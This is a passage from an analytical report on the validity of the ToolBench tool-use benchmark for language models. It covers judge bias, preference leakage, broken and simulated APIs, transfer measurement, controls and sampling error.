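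Du and colleagues report that four to six rounds of the loop improve the pass rate by up to 20% on their datasets. Their comparison with the loop switched off shows a much larger gain, from 19.6% to 58.9% on I2-Instruction and from 15.8% to 63.2% on I3-Instruction. These figures are hard to reconcile with a 20% gain, unless that gain is measured from the end of the first round.

Retrying until a judge accepts an answer gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. Suppose a task is beyond the system, and the judge wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability *e*. After *k* independent attempts, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ. If *e* is 5%, the system passes 5% of the time with one attempt and 26% with six. If the same judge awards the final mark, it will probably accept the same bad answer again. Real attempts are not independent, and the judge's reasons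 for rejecting an answer may lead the search to better APIs, so the formula illustrates the risk but does not estimate AnyTool's inflation.

The only human check covered I1-Instruction, a group of single-tool tasks, and people disagreed with GPT-4's verdict in only about four of the 115 cases. Even if GPT-4 wrongly accepted all four, correcting them would lower AnyTool's pass rate there only from 52.2% to about 48.7%, still well above the 36.5% that GPT-4 reached with the reference APIs and no loop. So most of the gain in that group is real. The multi-tool groups, where the loop added most, had no such check, and I3-Instruction has only 38 tasks after filtering.

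Retrying is also sensible in a product, since GPT-4 can review answers for real users too. The weakness is in the measurement, and using a different judge for the final score would have reduced it.

The method and the test are even more closely linked in AnyToolBench, a set of 400 tasks that Du and colleagues added. GPT-4 wrote the requests and reference solutions after exploring RapidAPI with the same functions that AnyTool's agents use to search it. AnyTool passed 73.8% of the tasks, while GPT-4 with ToolLLM's retriever, which had been trained on ChatGPT's requests, passed 36.6%. AnyTool may well search better, but the tasks started from APIs that a similar GPT-4 search had already found.

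### Do judges favour their own pupils?

A judge may score a model too highly if the model has learned a style the judge favors from the judge's own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage* and tested it in a controlled experiment. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had all three large models judge the trained copies against each other on two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

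Their preference leakage score compares each student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with the average of its win rates under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 10/50, or 20%. The score is the mean of the two students' excesses, so it is a relative difference, not a difference in percentage points.

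With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the teacher pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for LLaMA and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and LLaMA. A larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B, showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues then varied the conditions for the pair with the strongest effect.

| Relation of judge to training data, or training method | Preference leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
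| Judge wrote the data | 23.6 |
| A model trained on the judge's outputs wrote the data | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| A model of the same series wrote the data | 8.9 |
| A model of the same family but another series wrote the data | 2.8 |
| DPO on the judge's preferences instead of imitation | 5.2 |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | −2.7 |

The score also rose with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and was highest for the smallest students. Contamination, by contrast, tends to affect large models more because they memorise more. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier identified which of three teachers had trained a student 82.4% of the time, so the answers do contain traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which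 suggests that style explains much of the effect.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge each other's answers in every combination, for a total of 9,312 judgements. Answers got 6.7 points more support from a judge of their own family than from other judges, and the effect remained after controls for quality, including human verdicts. Judges also found their own family's answers about twice as predictable, token by token, and adding predictability to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. Neither study measured preference for student models trained to imitate a judge's writing, but their answers should also be predictable to that judge.

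Two other studies found little evidence that judges favour their own model family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared a GPT and a Gemini judge and found no consistent advantage for either judge's own family. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, come closest to the situation on ToolBench. They trained small models on dental-coaching dialogues written by Claude and had five judges score the models. No judge met their criterion for favouring its own family or the source of the training data. However, the study was small and included no models trained on another teacher's dialogues for comparison.

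None of these experiments used ToolBench, so preference leakage there is an inference. ToolLLaMA in 2023 met the conditions under which Li and colleagues found the most leakage. It was a small model trained to imitate tool-use data from ChatGPT, and ChatGPT was the judge. But leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, and whether a hotel search returned a hotel is fairly definite. The effect is probably smaller on the pass rate than on the win rate, where the judge also weighs how rich an answer is. It should also be smaller when the judge is a much later GPT model. Researchers have measured how far ToolBench scores depend on the pass rule and the judge's version, as in TP-LLaMA's re-test, but measuring preference leakage directly would require training one copy of a model on ChatGPT's solutions and another on, say, Claude's solutions to the same tasks, then having both teachers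 judge both copies.

Developers can easily weaken the link between training data and scorer by choosing judges unrelated to the data. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models that learn from larger ones, describes a panel of three judges from three companies, none from the teacher's or student's model family. The judges mark answers against the source text rather than the teacher's answer, so a student gains nothing by sounding like its teacher.

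### When matching the test is legitimate

Matching training to the test can be defended on the grounds that training is supposed to prepare a model for its job, and a good test resembles that job. A company that wants an assistant for RapidAPI services, with ToolBench's finishing functions and a short list of tools chosen in advance, should train on exactly such data, because knowing the format is part of the skill its assistant needs. Qin and colleagues defend the reference APIs in this way, saying that they simulate a user who specifies which APIs to use.

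The argument is sound where the test matches the intended use, and many applications do give a model a short, fixed list of tools. It is weaker for a model meant to handle thousands of APIs. Qin and colleagues themselves criticise earlier work in their introduction for assuming that users will pick the ideal APIs in advance, which they call infeasible with a large collection. The argument also doesn't cover every way in which the training matches the test. Real users leave out parameters that ChatGPT was told to include, and they judge an answer by whether it gets them a hotel room, not by whether it contains the word "sorry". Even where the match is good, a tuned model may outscore an untuned one only because it was trained for the task, so some researchers give every model the same task training before comparing them.

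## How changing APIs and simulated replacements affect the score

An unchanged model can get a different ToolBench score a few months later because the benchmark's tasks depend on web services that their operators can change or withdraw. In early 2024, Guo and colleagues repeated part of the original test to see how much the scores had changed. They then replaced the live services with recorded and simulated ones, which made the test more stable but also changed what it measures.

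### The attempt to reproduce the 2023 scores

The team used the 200 I1-Instruction tasks, the same ChatGPT version and the same ToolLLaMA weights as the revised *ToolLLM* paper, and followed the original settings.

| Model and procedure | Reported in 2023 (%) | Reproduced (%) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, single path | 41.5 | 35.2 | −15.2% |
| ChatGPT, tree search | 54.5 | 53.2 | −2.4% |
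| ToolLLaMA, single path | 25.0 | 15.0 | −40.0% |
| ToolLLaMA, tree search | 57.0 | 34.0 | −40.4% |

(The paper gives the first change as −32.5%, which is an arithmetic error.)

ChatGPT's drops could be noise, since its repeated runs on these tasks differed by up to 8.5 points. ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop with tree search is too large to be noise, but worse APIs may not be the main cause. In September 2024, Guo and colleagues reported faults in their code for running ToolLLaMA in their project's README. On the I1-Instruction tasks of their successor benchmark, the corrected code raised ToolLLaMA's score with tree search from 44.5% to 61.0%. The notice doesn't mention the reproduction, but if the same faulty code produced the 34.0%, a similar loss of 16.5 points would account for most of the drop.

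ChatGPT's score with tree search hardly moved, which is odd because many of the APIs had stopped responding by then. ToolEval's credit for unsolvable tasks probably hid the effect, because a failed API can turn a solved task into an "unsolvable" one without lowering the model's score.

### How many APIs had stopped working

To find out how many APIs still worked, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each of ToolBench's 16,464 APIs and sorted the responses by keyword.

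| Result | APIs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4 |
| Parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8 |
| No connection | 2,426 | 14.7 |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4 |
| Parameter error | 591 | 3.6 |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5 |
| Other error | 248 | 1.5 |

The paper describes the failing 55.6% as APIs with an unstable status, but this overstates how much RapidAPI had deteriorated. The failures include 4,247 APIs with parsing errors, which came from the way ToolBench's own software had processed the API documentation and which the team fixed in its new benchmark. Those APIs may or may not have been working. Excluding them, 7,311 of 12,217 calls succeeded, or about 60%.

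The other failures are not all dead services either. The "no connection" group includes timeouts and rate limits, which may be temporary, and some parameter errors could be GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes. The scan could also miss failures, because it counted any response without an error keyword as a success, even if the response contained nothing useful. It is therefore a rough snapshot, but a loss of thousands of APIs within a year is still substantial, since Qin and colleagues had removed non-working APIs when they built the collection.

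The team also tested how much such losses affect scores. They randomly picked 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that still worked and made every call to them return a message that the API had given no useful information. Scores on I1-Instruction fell considerably as more tools went down. The drop was visible because this experiment used a stricter score that gives no credit for unsolvable tasks.

### Recorded and simulated responses

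StableToolBench, the successor that the team built, sends each tool call to a "virtual API server", which works as follows:

1. The server looks for the call in a cache, a store of earlier calls and their responses. The category, tool, API name and parameters must all match.
2. If the call isn't there, the server tries the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response. It receives the API's documentation and up to five recorded calls as examples.
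4. The server saves the new response in the cache for next time.

When the team repeated the experiment with disabled tools on this server, scores barely changed. GPT-3.5 with tree search scored 68.1% with no tools disabled and 67.3% with half of them disabled. This was almost guaranteed, because the finished cache covered about 97% of the calls made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a separate check, so few calls would have reached a disabled API. The cache covered only 78% of the calls made by GPT-4 Turbo with tree search, and that model's score also held steady, which is better evidence that the simulator can stand in for disabled APIs.

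It is less clear how well the cache would work for a new model. An earlier version contained 91.6% of the final records but had responses for only about 35% of calls. The records added last raised that share to its final level, probably because they came from running these or similar models on the same tasks.

Three people compared real and simulated responses from 70 APIs and could not reliably tell them apart; if anything, they found the simulated ones more realistic. But the simulator's prompt requires it to leave the error field empty and return 100 to 200 words of useful content, even when the recorded examples are mostly error messages. In the request about the newborn cat, a simulated hotel API would return plausible hotels whether or not they exist. Guo and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a test of tool use only needs reasonable values, such as a believable temperature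 for today, even if they are inaccurate.

That argument is fair for a weather lookup but weaker when one call depends on another. The simulator receives one call at a time, so if a model miscopies the code for downtown Houston, nothing in the simulator's input reveals the mistake. A real hotel service would probably return an error or hotels in another city.

### The solvable pass rate

The second change was to the tasks and the judge. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 voted on whether each of the 1,100 test tasks could be solved with its tools, and the team kept the 765 that a majority judged solvable. That included about 79% of single-tool tasks but only 58% of those that need several tools. Each model's votes matched human labels in 71% to 82% of cases, so the list must still contain some impossible tasks.

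GPT-4 Turbo then replaced ChatGPT as the judge of the answers. The solvable pass rate is the average mark over the 765 tasks, with 1 for a solved answer and 0 for an unsolved one. An unsure verdict presumably earns half a mark. (The paper's wording gives the half mark to unsolved answers, which looks like a slip.)

| Model | Single path (%) | Tree search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA, as published | 33.9 | 46.6 |
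| ToolLLaMA, corrected code | 48.2 | 54.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 46.6 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 48.2 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.1 | 60.6 |

With tree search, the correction cuts ToolLLaMA's deficit to GPT-3.5 from 16.4 points to 8.4. Along a single path, ToolLLaMA goes from well behind GPT-3.5 to slightly ahead. The leaderboard on Guo and colleagues' project page still has the old figures, which make ToolLLaMA look much worse.

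The new code raised ToolLLaMA's pass rate by eight points but, judging by the group scores, did not raise its win rate. The README gives the corrected average win rate with tree search as 54.0%, measured against GPT-3.5 on a single path, but the six group scores beside it average 46.1%. Before the correction, the average was 47.7%.

The choice of judge matters as much as the faulty code did. The team first scored its February 2024 runs with a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, then found that version unstable and rescored the same runs in May with a later one. With tree search, GPT-3.5 fell from 68.1% to 63.0%, GPT-4 from 69.7% to 58.5%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 73.2% to 60.6%. On the same answers, GPT-4 Turbo went from leading GPT-3.5 by five points to trailing it by two. Changing the simulator's version or settings had a smaller effect, about four points at most.

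### Whether the cache favours models trained on ToolBench

The team started the cache with calls recorded in ToolBench's training data and in earlier test runs. After filtering, 25,995 of the 164,980 records came from the training data, 2,393 from the test runs and the rest from new experiments. ToolLLaMA was trained to imitate the calls in the first group, so its calls might match cached ones more often than other models' calls do, and receive more real responses.

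The possible advantage looks small. With only the training and test records in the cache, the server answered 11.4% to 11.8% of each GPT model's calls from it. Guo and colleagues give no such figure for ToolLLaMA, and it could be higher. But many of these hits would be simple calls, such as a request for all NBA news, that any model would write the same way. A real response also isn't necessarily an advantage, because the simulator, unlike a real API, is instructed to be helpful.

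The scores by test group give a rough check on whether recorded training calls helped ToolLLaMA, since they could help only where the test uses tools from the training data. With the corrected code and tree search, ToolLLaMA trailed GPT-3.5 by an average of 7.6 points in the three groups with familiar tools and 9.2 points in the three with new ones. A large advantage from the recorded calls should have produced a wider difference between these averages, but single groups vary so much (from 2 points ahead to 26 behind) that the averages could hide a small advantage. Comparing pass rates on tasks with recorded responses and tasks with simulated ones would settle whether the recorded calls helped.

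### MirrorAPI, a model trained to imitate APIs

A simulator that runs on a commercial model changes whenever the company updates or retires that model. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, therefore trained a small open model to act as the simulator. They collected RapidAPI's tools again, in April 2024 according to their Hugging Face dataset page. They used a language model to generate use cases for each API and matching calls, then sent up to 200 calls to each working API.

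The team discarded most failed calls but kept about 10,000 that failed because of missing or wrong parameters, so that the simulator would learn to reject bad requests. GPT-4o removed responses that contradicted the documentation and wrote more examples for APIs that had few. The resulting dataset had 95,272 training pairs from 7,437 APIs. For 44,440 of them, OpenAI's o1-preview also wrote an explanation of how the API might have arrived at its response. The team trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on both kinds of example together. In normal use, the model gives only the response. Its responses were closer to the real ones this way than when it wrote an explanation first.

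The simulated responses were compared with real ones using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share.

| Simulator | APIs in MirrorAPI's training data | New APIs, successful calls | New APIs, failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorAPI | 74.2 to 86.3 | 35.6 | 89.9 |
| o1-preview | 12.1 to 15.9 | 19.2 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 to 14.8 | 13.4 | 10.7 |

MirrorAPI scores far higher than the general models on APIs it trained on, but its score on successful calls roughly halves when the API is new. The last column is high probably because error messages follow a few patterns that a model can learn. The general models had not seen those patterns. GPT-4o rated how well each simulator followed the documentation and the request, and for failed calls it gave its own simulated responses 2.1 out of 10 and MirrorAPI's 8.3. A general model seems to accept calls that a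 real API would refuse, which is also a reason to doubt the GPT-4 Turbo simulator in the first version of the benchmark.

BLEU penalises harmless differences, such as a temperature reading from a different day, so the team also compared how tool-using models scored with real and simulated APIs. Many of the reference APIs in the old test tasks no longer existed, so the team wrote new tasks and kept 158 for which GPT-4o judged all the APIs to be working. Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, while scores with GPT-4o as the simulator were much lower. Simulating an API therefore doesn't always raise a model's score. But the filter had removed every task with a broken API, so the close match applies only to working APIs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that MirrorAPI does not reproduce connection failures, and that tool-using models need to handle them.

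On calls from the StableToolBench cache, the general MirrorAPI scored 27.1 BLEU. Further training on about 110,000 records from that cache raised the score to 84.9. The resulting model, MirrorAPI-Cache, now simulates the APIs when the benchmark runs on MirrorAPI. The question about ToolBench's training calls also applies to this model, since the cache contains those calls.

With MirrorAPI-Cache supplying the responses and GPT-4o as judge, ToolLLaMA with tree search has a solvable pass rate of 22.9% and GPT-4o 30.9%. The averages of the six group scores are slightly higher, at 24.0% and 32.3%. Tree search barely improves either model's score. Guo and colleagues attribute this to fewer APIs failing, which leaves fewer dead ends. If they are right, tree search helped earlier partly because it let models retry when a service was down.

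### RapidAPI's sale and the ways to run ToolBench now

In November 2024, the Finnish telecoms company Nokia announced that it had bought the RapidAPI marketplace, along with Rapid's other technology and its research unit. Wooden (2024), in *Nokia reinforces its API push with purchase of Rapid*, reports that Nokia planned to merge the technology with its own platform, which gives software developers access to mobile network functions. Nokia (2025) was still promoting the marketplace the following February as the world's largest public API hub, and Slashdot's *Nokia API Hub Description* lists it under its new name at its old web address. Developers list their own APIs there and charge for them, so the selection would keep changing whoever owned the marketplace.

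Users can run ToolBench in three ways in 2026. The original set-up sends calls to RapidAPI through a server run by the ToolBench team and requires a key from them. Guo and colleagues' README includes advice for applicants who have waited a long time for a reply. The *ToolBench* repository had 167 open issues in late October 2026, and its code had last changed in May 2025. The ToolBench README, in the copy on Ecosyste.ms, has pointed users to StableToolBench since March 2024.

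StableToolBench provides both the cache with a GPT-4 Turbo simulator and the newer server with MirrorAPI-Cache. The newer server can run entirely on a user's own computers because the team has released the simulator on Hugging Face, along with a small model that judges whether the final answer meets the request. That judge agreed with people on 88.3% of a sample of 77 answers. It is more lenient than the pass rate, and its scores with tree search are 37.5% for ToolLLaMA and 45.3% for GPT-4o.

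### Comparisons across years and versions

The published I1-Instruction scores for ToolLLaMA's second version, all with tree search, give an idea of how much the set-up affects the result. The third row comes from an older table still in the README's source text.

| APIs | Tasks | Judge | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, 2023 | 200 | ChatGPT | 57.0 |
| Live, early 2024 | 200 | ChatGPT | 34.0 |
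| Cache and simulator | 163 | GPT-4 Turbo, preview version | 59.8 |
| Cache and simulator, same answers | 163 | GPT-4 Turbo, later version | 44.5 |
| Cache and simulator, corrected code | 163 | GPT-4 Turbo, later version | 61.0 |
| MirrorAPI-Cache | 163 | GPT-4o | 28.4 |

The same set of weights has scored anywhere from 28% to 61%. A new model that scores 60% with MirrorAPI-Cache is therefore probably much better than ToolLLaMA, but one that scores 60% with the older server might be no better. For the same reason, the gap between GPT-4's pass rate from 2023 and GPT-5.2's recent ones doesn't measure progress, although GPT-5.2 is surely the stronger model.

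A solvable pass rate can't be compared with an original pass rate either, because the tasks, the judge and the treatment of unsolvable requests all differ. Two solvable pass rates are comparable only if they were measured with the same server, judge version and code for running the model. A paper that copies its baseline from an older leaderboard and runs only its own model breaks this condition, and the resulting error can be larger than the improvement it reports. The safe method is to rerun every model in one set-up, including the base model that was tuned.

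## What a valid test of transfer requires

Rerunning a tuned model and its base model in the same set-up shows how much the training raised the ToolBench score, but not that the model is now better at using tools in general. To support that claim, a researcher has to test both models on tools and requests outside ToolBench and know what else differs between the two tests.

### Construct validity

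Psychologists can't observe a personality trait directly, so they infer it from answers to a questionnaire and have to show that the questionnaire measures the trait, a property called construct validity. For language models, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. A test can therefore be valid for one claim and not for another. ToolBench may be a fair test of whether a model can answer requests with a short list of RapidAPI services, but a poor test of whether the model is better at using tools.

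The broader claim needs several kinds of evidence, including content validity, which means that the test covers the whole ability. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, sorts tool-use tests by whether they examine single calls, completed tasks or longer interactions, and it counts deciding whether to use a tool as part of the skill. ToolBench covers combinations of calls well, but it covers requests with missing details poorly because ChatGPT was instructed to include those details. The number of tasks is a poor guide to coverage. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) measures coverage by how many structurally different sequences of tools the tasks need, so a thousand requests that all need one search and one lookup would provide little coverage.

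Convergent validity means that a score agrees with other measures of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that it doesn't simply follow measures of something else. Both are hard to show by comparing different models, because large models do better on almost everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract "abilities" from benchmark scores, the result is often a stand-in for model size. If large models lead on both ToolBench and another tool-use test, the scores may agree only because both reflect model size. Comparing a tuned model with its own base model avoids this problem, since both are the same size. Researchers can also run both models on tests that need no tools. If the tuned model gains as much on those tests as on the tool-use tests, the training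 probably improved something more general, such as following instructions.

A benchmark has predictive validity if its scores predict performance in actual use. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark's tasks, simulated users and permissions may differ from those of a product, so developers have to show that a finding transfers to their product.

### What can change between training and test

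Four things can differ between ToolBench and a new test.

| What changes | On ToolBench | On another test |
|---|---|---|
| The APIs | RapidAPI services | An airline's booking functions |
| The call format | A thought, an API name and parameters, with special finishing functions | Plain JSON (a standard data format) or program code |
| The kind of interaction | Several calls for one complete request | A single call, or a conversation in which the user adds details |
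| The scorer | An LLM judge | A comparison with a reference call, or a check of a database |

Well-known tests of tool use are scored in very different ways. According to *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) checks the structure of individual calls, while τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, checks the final state of a database. Tests built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, use LLM judges or scoring rubrics.

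ToolBench's own test groups vary only the request and the tools. Moving to τ-bench changes all four things at once. If a ToolBench-tuned model improves there too, that is strong evidence of a general skill, but if it doesn't, the reason could be any of the four. To find the reason, a researcher has to change one thing at a time. For example, they could keep ToolBench's requests and APIs but ask for the calls in JSON and rename the finishing functions, to see whether the gain came from the format.

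### The transfer gain and the transfer ratio

Let *S*₀ and *S*₁ be the scores of the base model and the tuned model on the source benchmark, here ToolBench, and *T*₀ and *T*₁ their scores on the new test. Then

transfer gain = *T*₁ − *T*₀

transfer ratio = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀).

A ratio of 1 means the model gained as many points on the new test as on ToolBench, 0 means no transfer, and a negative ratio usually means the training made the model worse on the new test.

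In a hypothetical example, training raises a model's ToolBench score from 30% to 60% but its score on a new test only from 40% to 46%, so the transfer ratio is 6/30, or 0.2. A researcher then scores the original and trained models on ToolBench in two more ways to find out why the ratio is so low.

| Test (invented figures) | Base model (%) | Tuned model (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, usual set-up | 30 | 60 | 30 |
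| ToolBench, with a program that repairs malformed calls | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| ToolBench, with repairs and human marking | 38 | 47 | 9 |
| New test | 40 | 46 | 6 |

Repairing malformed calls helps only the base model, so 12 of the 30 points came from knowing the format. Human marking removes another 9, which came from answers that pleased the usual judge without resolving the request. The remaining 9 points are skill at ToolBench's tasks, and the gain on the new test is two-thirds of that. The ratio of 0.2 is the right figure for someone who wants to know how much of an advertised gain to expect elsewhere. For someone who wants to know whether the skill carries over, 6/9 is more useful. (The split isn't exact, because the shares can change if the researcher switches to human marking before repairing the calls.)

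The transfer ratio can mislead when the base model has little room to improve. If it already scores 92% on the new test, it can gain at most 8 points, so a source gain of 30 points can't give a ratio above 0.27. The two scores may also be on different scales. For instance, ToolEval gives credit for unsolvable tasks, which shrinks the source gain and inflates the ratio.

An index of this kind is least reliable when the source gain is tiny. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain on mathematics. Two models trained for the paper from the same Qwen base model averaged 45% and 44% on four other reasoning tests, but their index values were 68.6 and 741.5. Part of the difference appears to be an error, because the first value matches gains in points and the second matches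 relative gains. But using relative gains for both still gives 86 and 741, and using points gives 69 and 305. The second model had improved by less than 5 points in mathematics, so its index divides by a very small number.

One test with a low base score can dominate an average relative gain. On ACPBench, a planning test and one of the four used here, the base model scored only 10.7%, and both trained models reached almost 70%. That test accounts for all of their average relative gain, since their losses on two of the other tests outweigh their gains on the third. It is therefore safer to publish both gains for each test in percentage points, with margins of error, and to treat the ratio as a supplement.

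### Controls

A valid test compares the tuned model with the exact version of the base model from which training started. A comparison with GPT-4 shows how good the tuned model is, but not what the training added. The tuned and base models must also have the same tools, step limit and search procedure, since tree search alone can raise a score considerably.

The base model should also get a fair chance to use the format, with worked examples in its prompt and another try after a malformed call. The same concern applies beyond ToolBench, since Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require structured output, such as JSON, in at least some tasks. They recommend testing format skills separately and allowing retries.

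These steps show what the training added, but not whether ToolBench's data in particular was responsible. To test that, the researcher needs to train a second model from the same base on a similar amount of different tool-use data. If the second model improves as much on the new test, the gain can be explained by reasonable tool-use training in general.

The new test should have a judge unrelated to the training data or, better, an executable check, such as whether a booking exists in the database. The researcher should also search the training data for copies of test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

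Finally, the new test must play no part in choosing the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best. A researcher can unintentionally inflate a score in the same way by saving ten snapshots during training and reporting the one that does best on the new test. If each snapshot solves half of 200 tasks on average and their errors are independent, the best score will typically be about 5 percentage points too high. The researcher should choose the snapshot on separate development tasks and run the new test only after the choice is final.

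### Giving every model the same task training

Even with these controls, one model may do better on a test because its earlier training included similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that developers can't realistically be stopped from training on such tasks, and that doing so isn't cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and in time everyone adopted it. They propose giving every model the same task training before comparing them.

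They tested the idea on 56 base models, with MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). To separate the effect of a model's age from that of its computing budget, they fitted the equation

accuracy = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*,

where *C* is the computation used in the model's main training, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, *r* is the accuracy of guessing, and *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the newer models' lead at equal computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

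The team next trained all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests. As a check, they gave task training to some of the older models, which then led the other older models by 8.6 and 22.3 points. Training both groups further reduced these leads to 0.6 points.

Equal scores after training don't prove that the original lead came only from familiarity with the task, because the extra training may have taught the weaker models the skill itself. This is a real possibility when the training includes 600,000 mathematics problems. For the multiple-choice tests, a second experiment involved no training, so it gives better evidence that the newer models were mostly better at the multiple-choice format rather than more knowledgeable. ARC and HellaSwag are normally scored by which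 answer the model assigns the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead on them. When the same questions were presented with a list of options to choose from, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. The reverse change on MMLU reduced their lead from about 7 points to less than 1.

In a larger follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking of the models. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, tuning every model before testing leads to a stable outcome in which models rank by their underlying quality. Current leaderboards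 have no such stable outcome.

The method depends on the choice of training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small model on equal amounts of data from different sources and found that its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative needs no training set:

1. The model practises on a single labelled example by reinforcement learning, which teaches it the format.
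2. It answers the test questions several times without seeing the solutions, and receives a reward when an answer matches its own most common one.

Models that other groups had tuned for mathematics led their base model by 27 points on average before this procedure and by almost nothing after it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model trained on the outputs of a much stronger one, kept its lead, so the procedure doesn't erase every difference. Models did almost equally well on a half of the test that Wang and Heckel had kept back, so practising on the test questions seems to have caused little overfitting.

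A researcher could apply the idea to transfer from ToolBench to BFCL by giving the base model and the ToolBench-tuned model the same short training on BFCL-style calls and then comparing them. If the tuned model still scored higher, familiarity with the format would be an unlikely explanation. The version without a training set is harder to apply, because two good runs of tool calls can differ in wording and order, which leaves no obvious majority answer. The adjusted score measures how good a model can become after adaptation. Zhang and colleagues accept that the ordinary score is the right one for a model that people will use as it is.

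### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the requests its makers could have written, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At a pass rate of 50%, where the error is largest, the margins for ToolBench's test sets are as follows.

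| Test set | Tasks | Margin (points either way) |
|---|---|---|
| All six ToolBench groups | 1,100 | 3 |
| StableToolBench's solvable tasks | 765 | 4 |
| One ToolBench group | 200 | 7 |
| I3-Instruction | 100 | 10 |
| I3-Instruction after AnyTool's filter | 38 | 16 |

These margins are for one model. The margin for the difference between two models with equal standard errors is √(2(1 − ρ)) times as large, where ρ is the correlation between their results across tasks. On 200 tasks, the margin grows from 7 to 10 points if the results are uncorrelated, as when each model gets its own sample of tasks, but stays at 7 if both models attempt the same tasks and ρ is 0.5. A base model and its tuned version should therefore always take the same tasks, and the researcher should analyse the differences task by task.

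In the invented example, a transfer gain of 6 points on 200 tasks would have an interval from about −1 to 13 points. The transfer ratio could then be from about zero to 0.43, even before allowing for error in the source gain. The researcher would need around 540 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points.

Repeated runs reduce the part of the error that comes from a model answering the same request differently each time. In an example by Miller, where task difficulty is spread evenly, four runs per task halve the variance, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a paired comparison on 164 tasks, and averaging over many runs lowers it to 1 or 2 points.

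All of this assumes that tasks are independent. ToolBench's may not be, so the margins in the table are minimums. ChatGPT wrote the requests in batches of ten, each based on the same few APIs, so one dead service could spoil several tasks at once. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this kind of clustering tripled the standard error.

### Tests that score tasks wrongly

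A large sample doesn't help if the new test marks attempts incorrectly. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist with two main conditions. Task validity means that a model can solve a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the scorer passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

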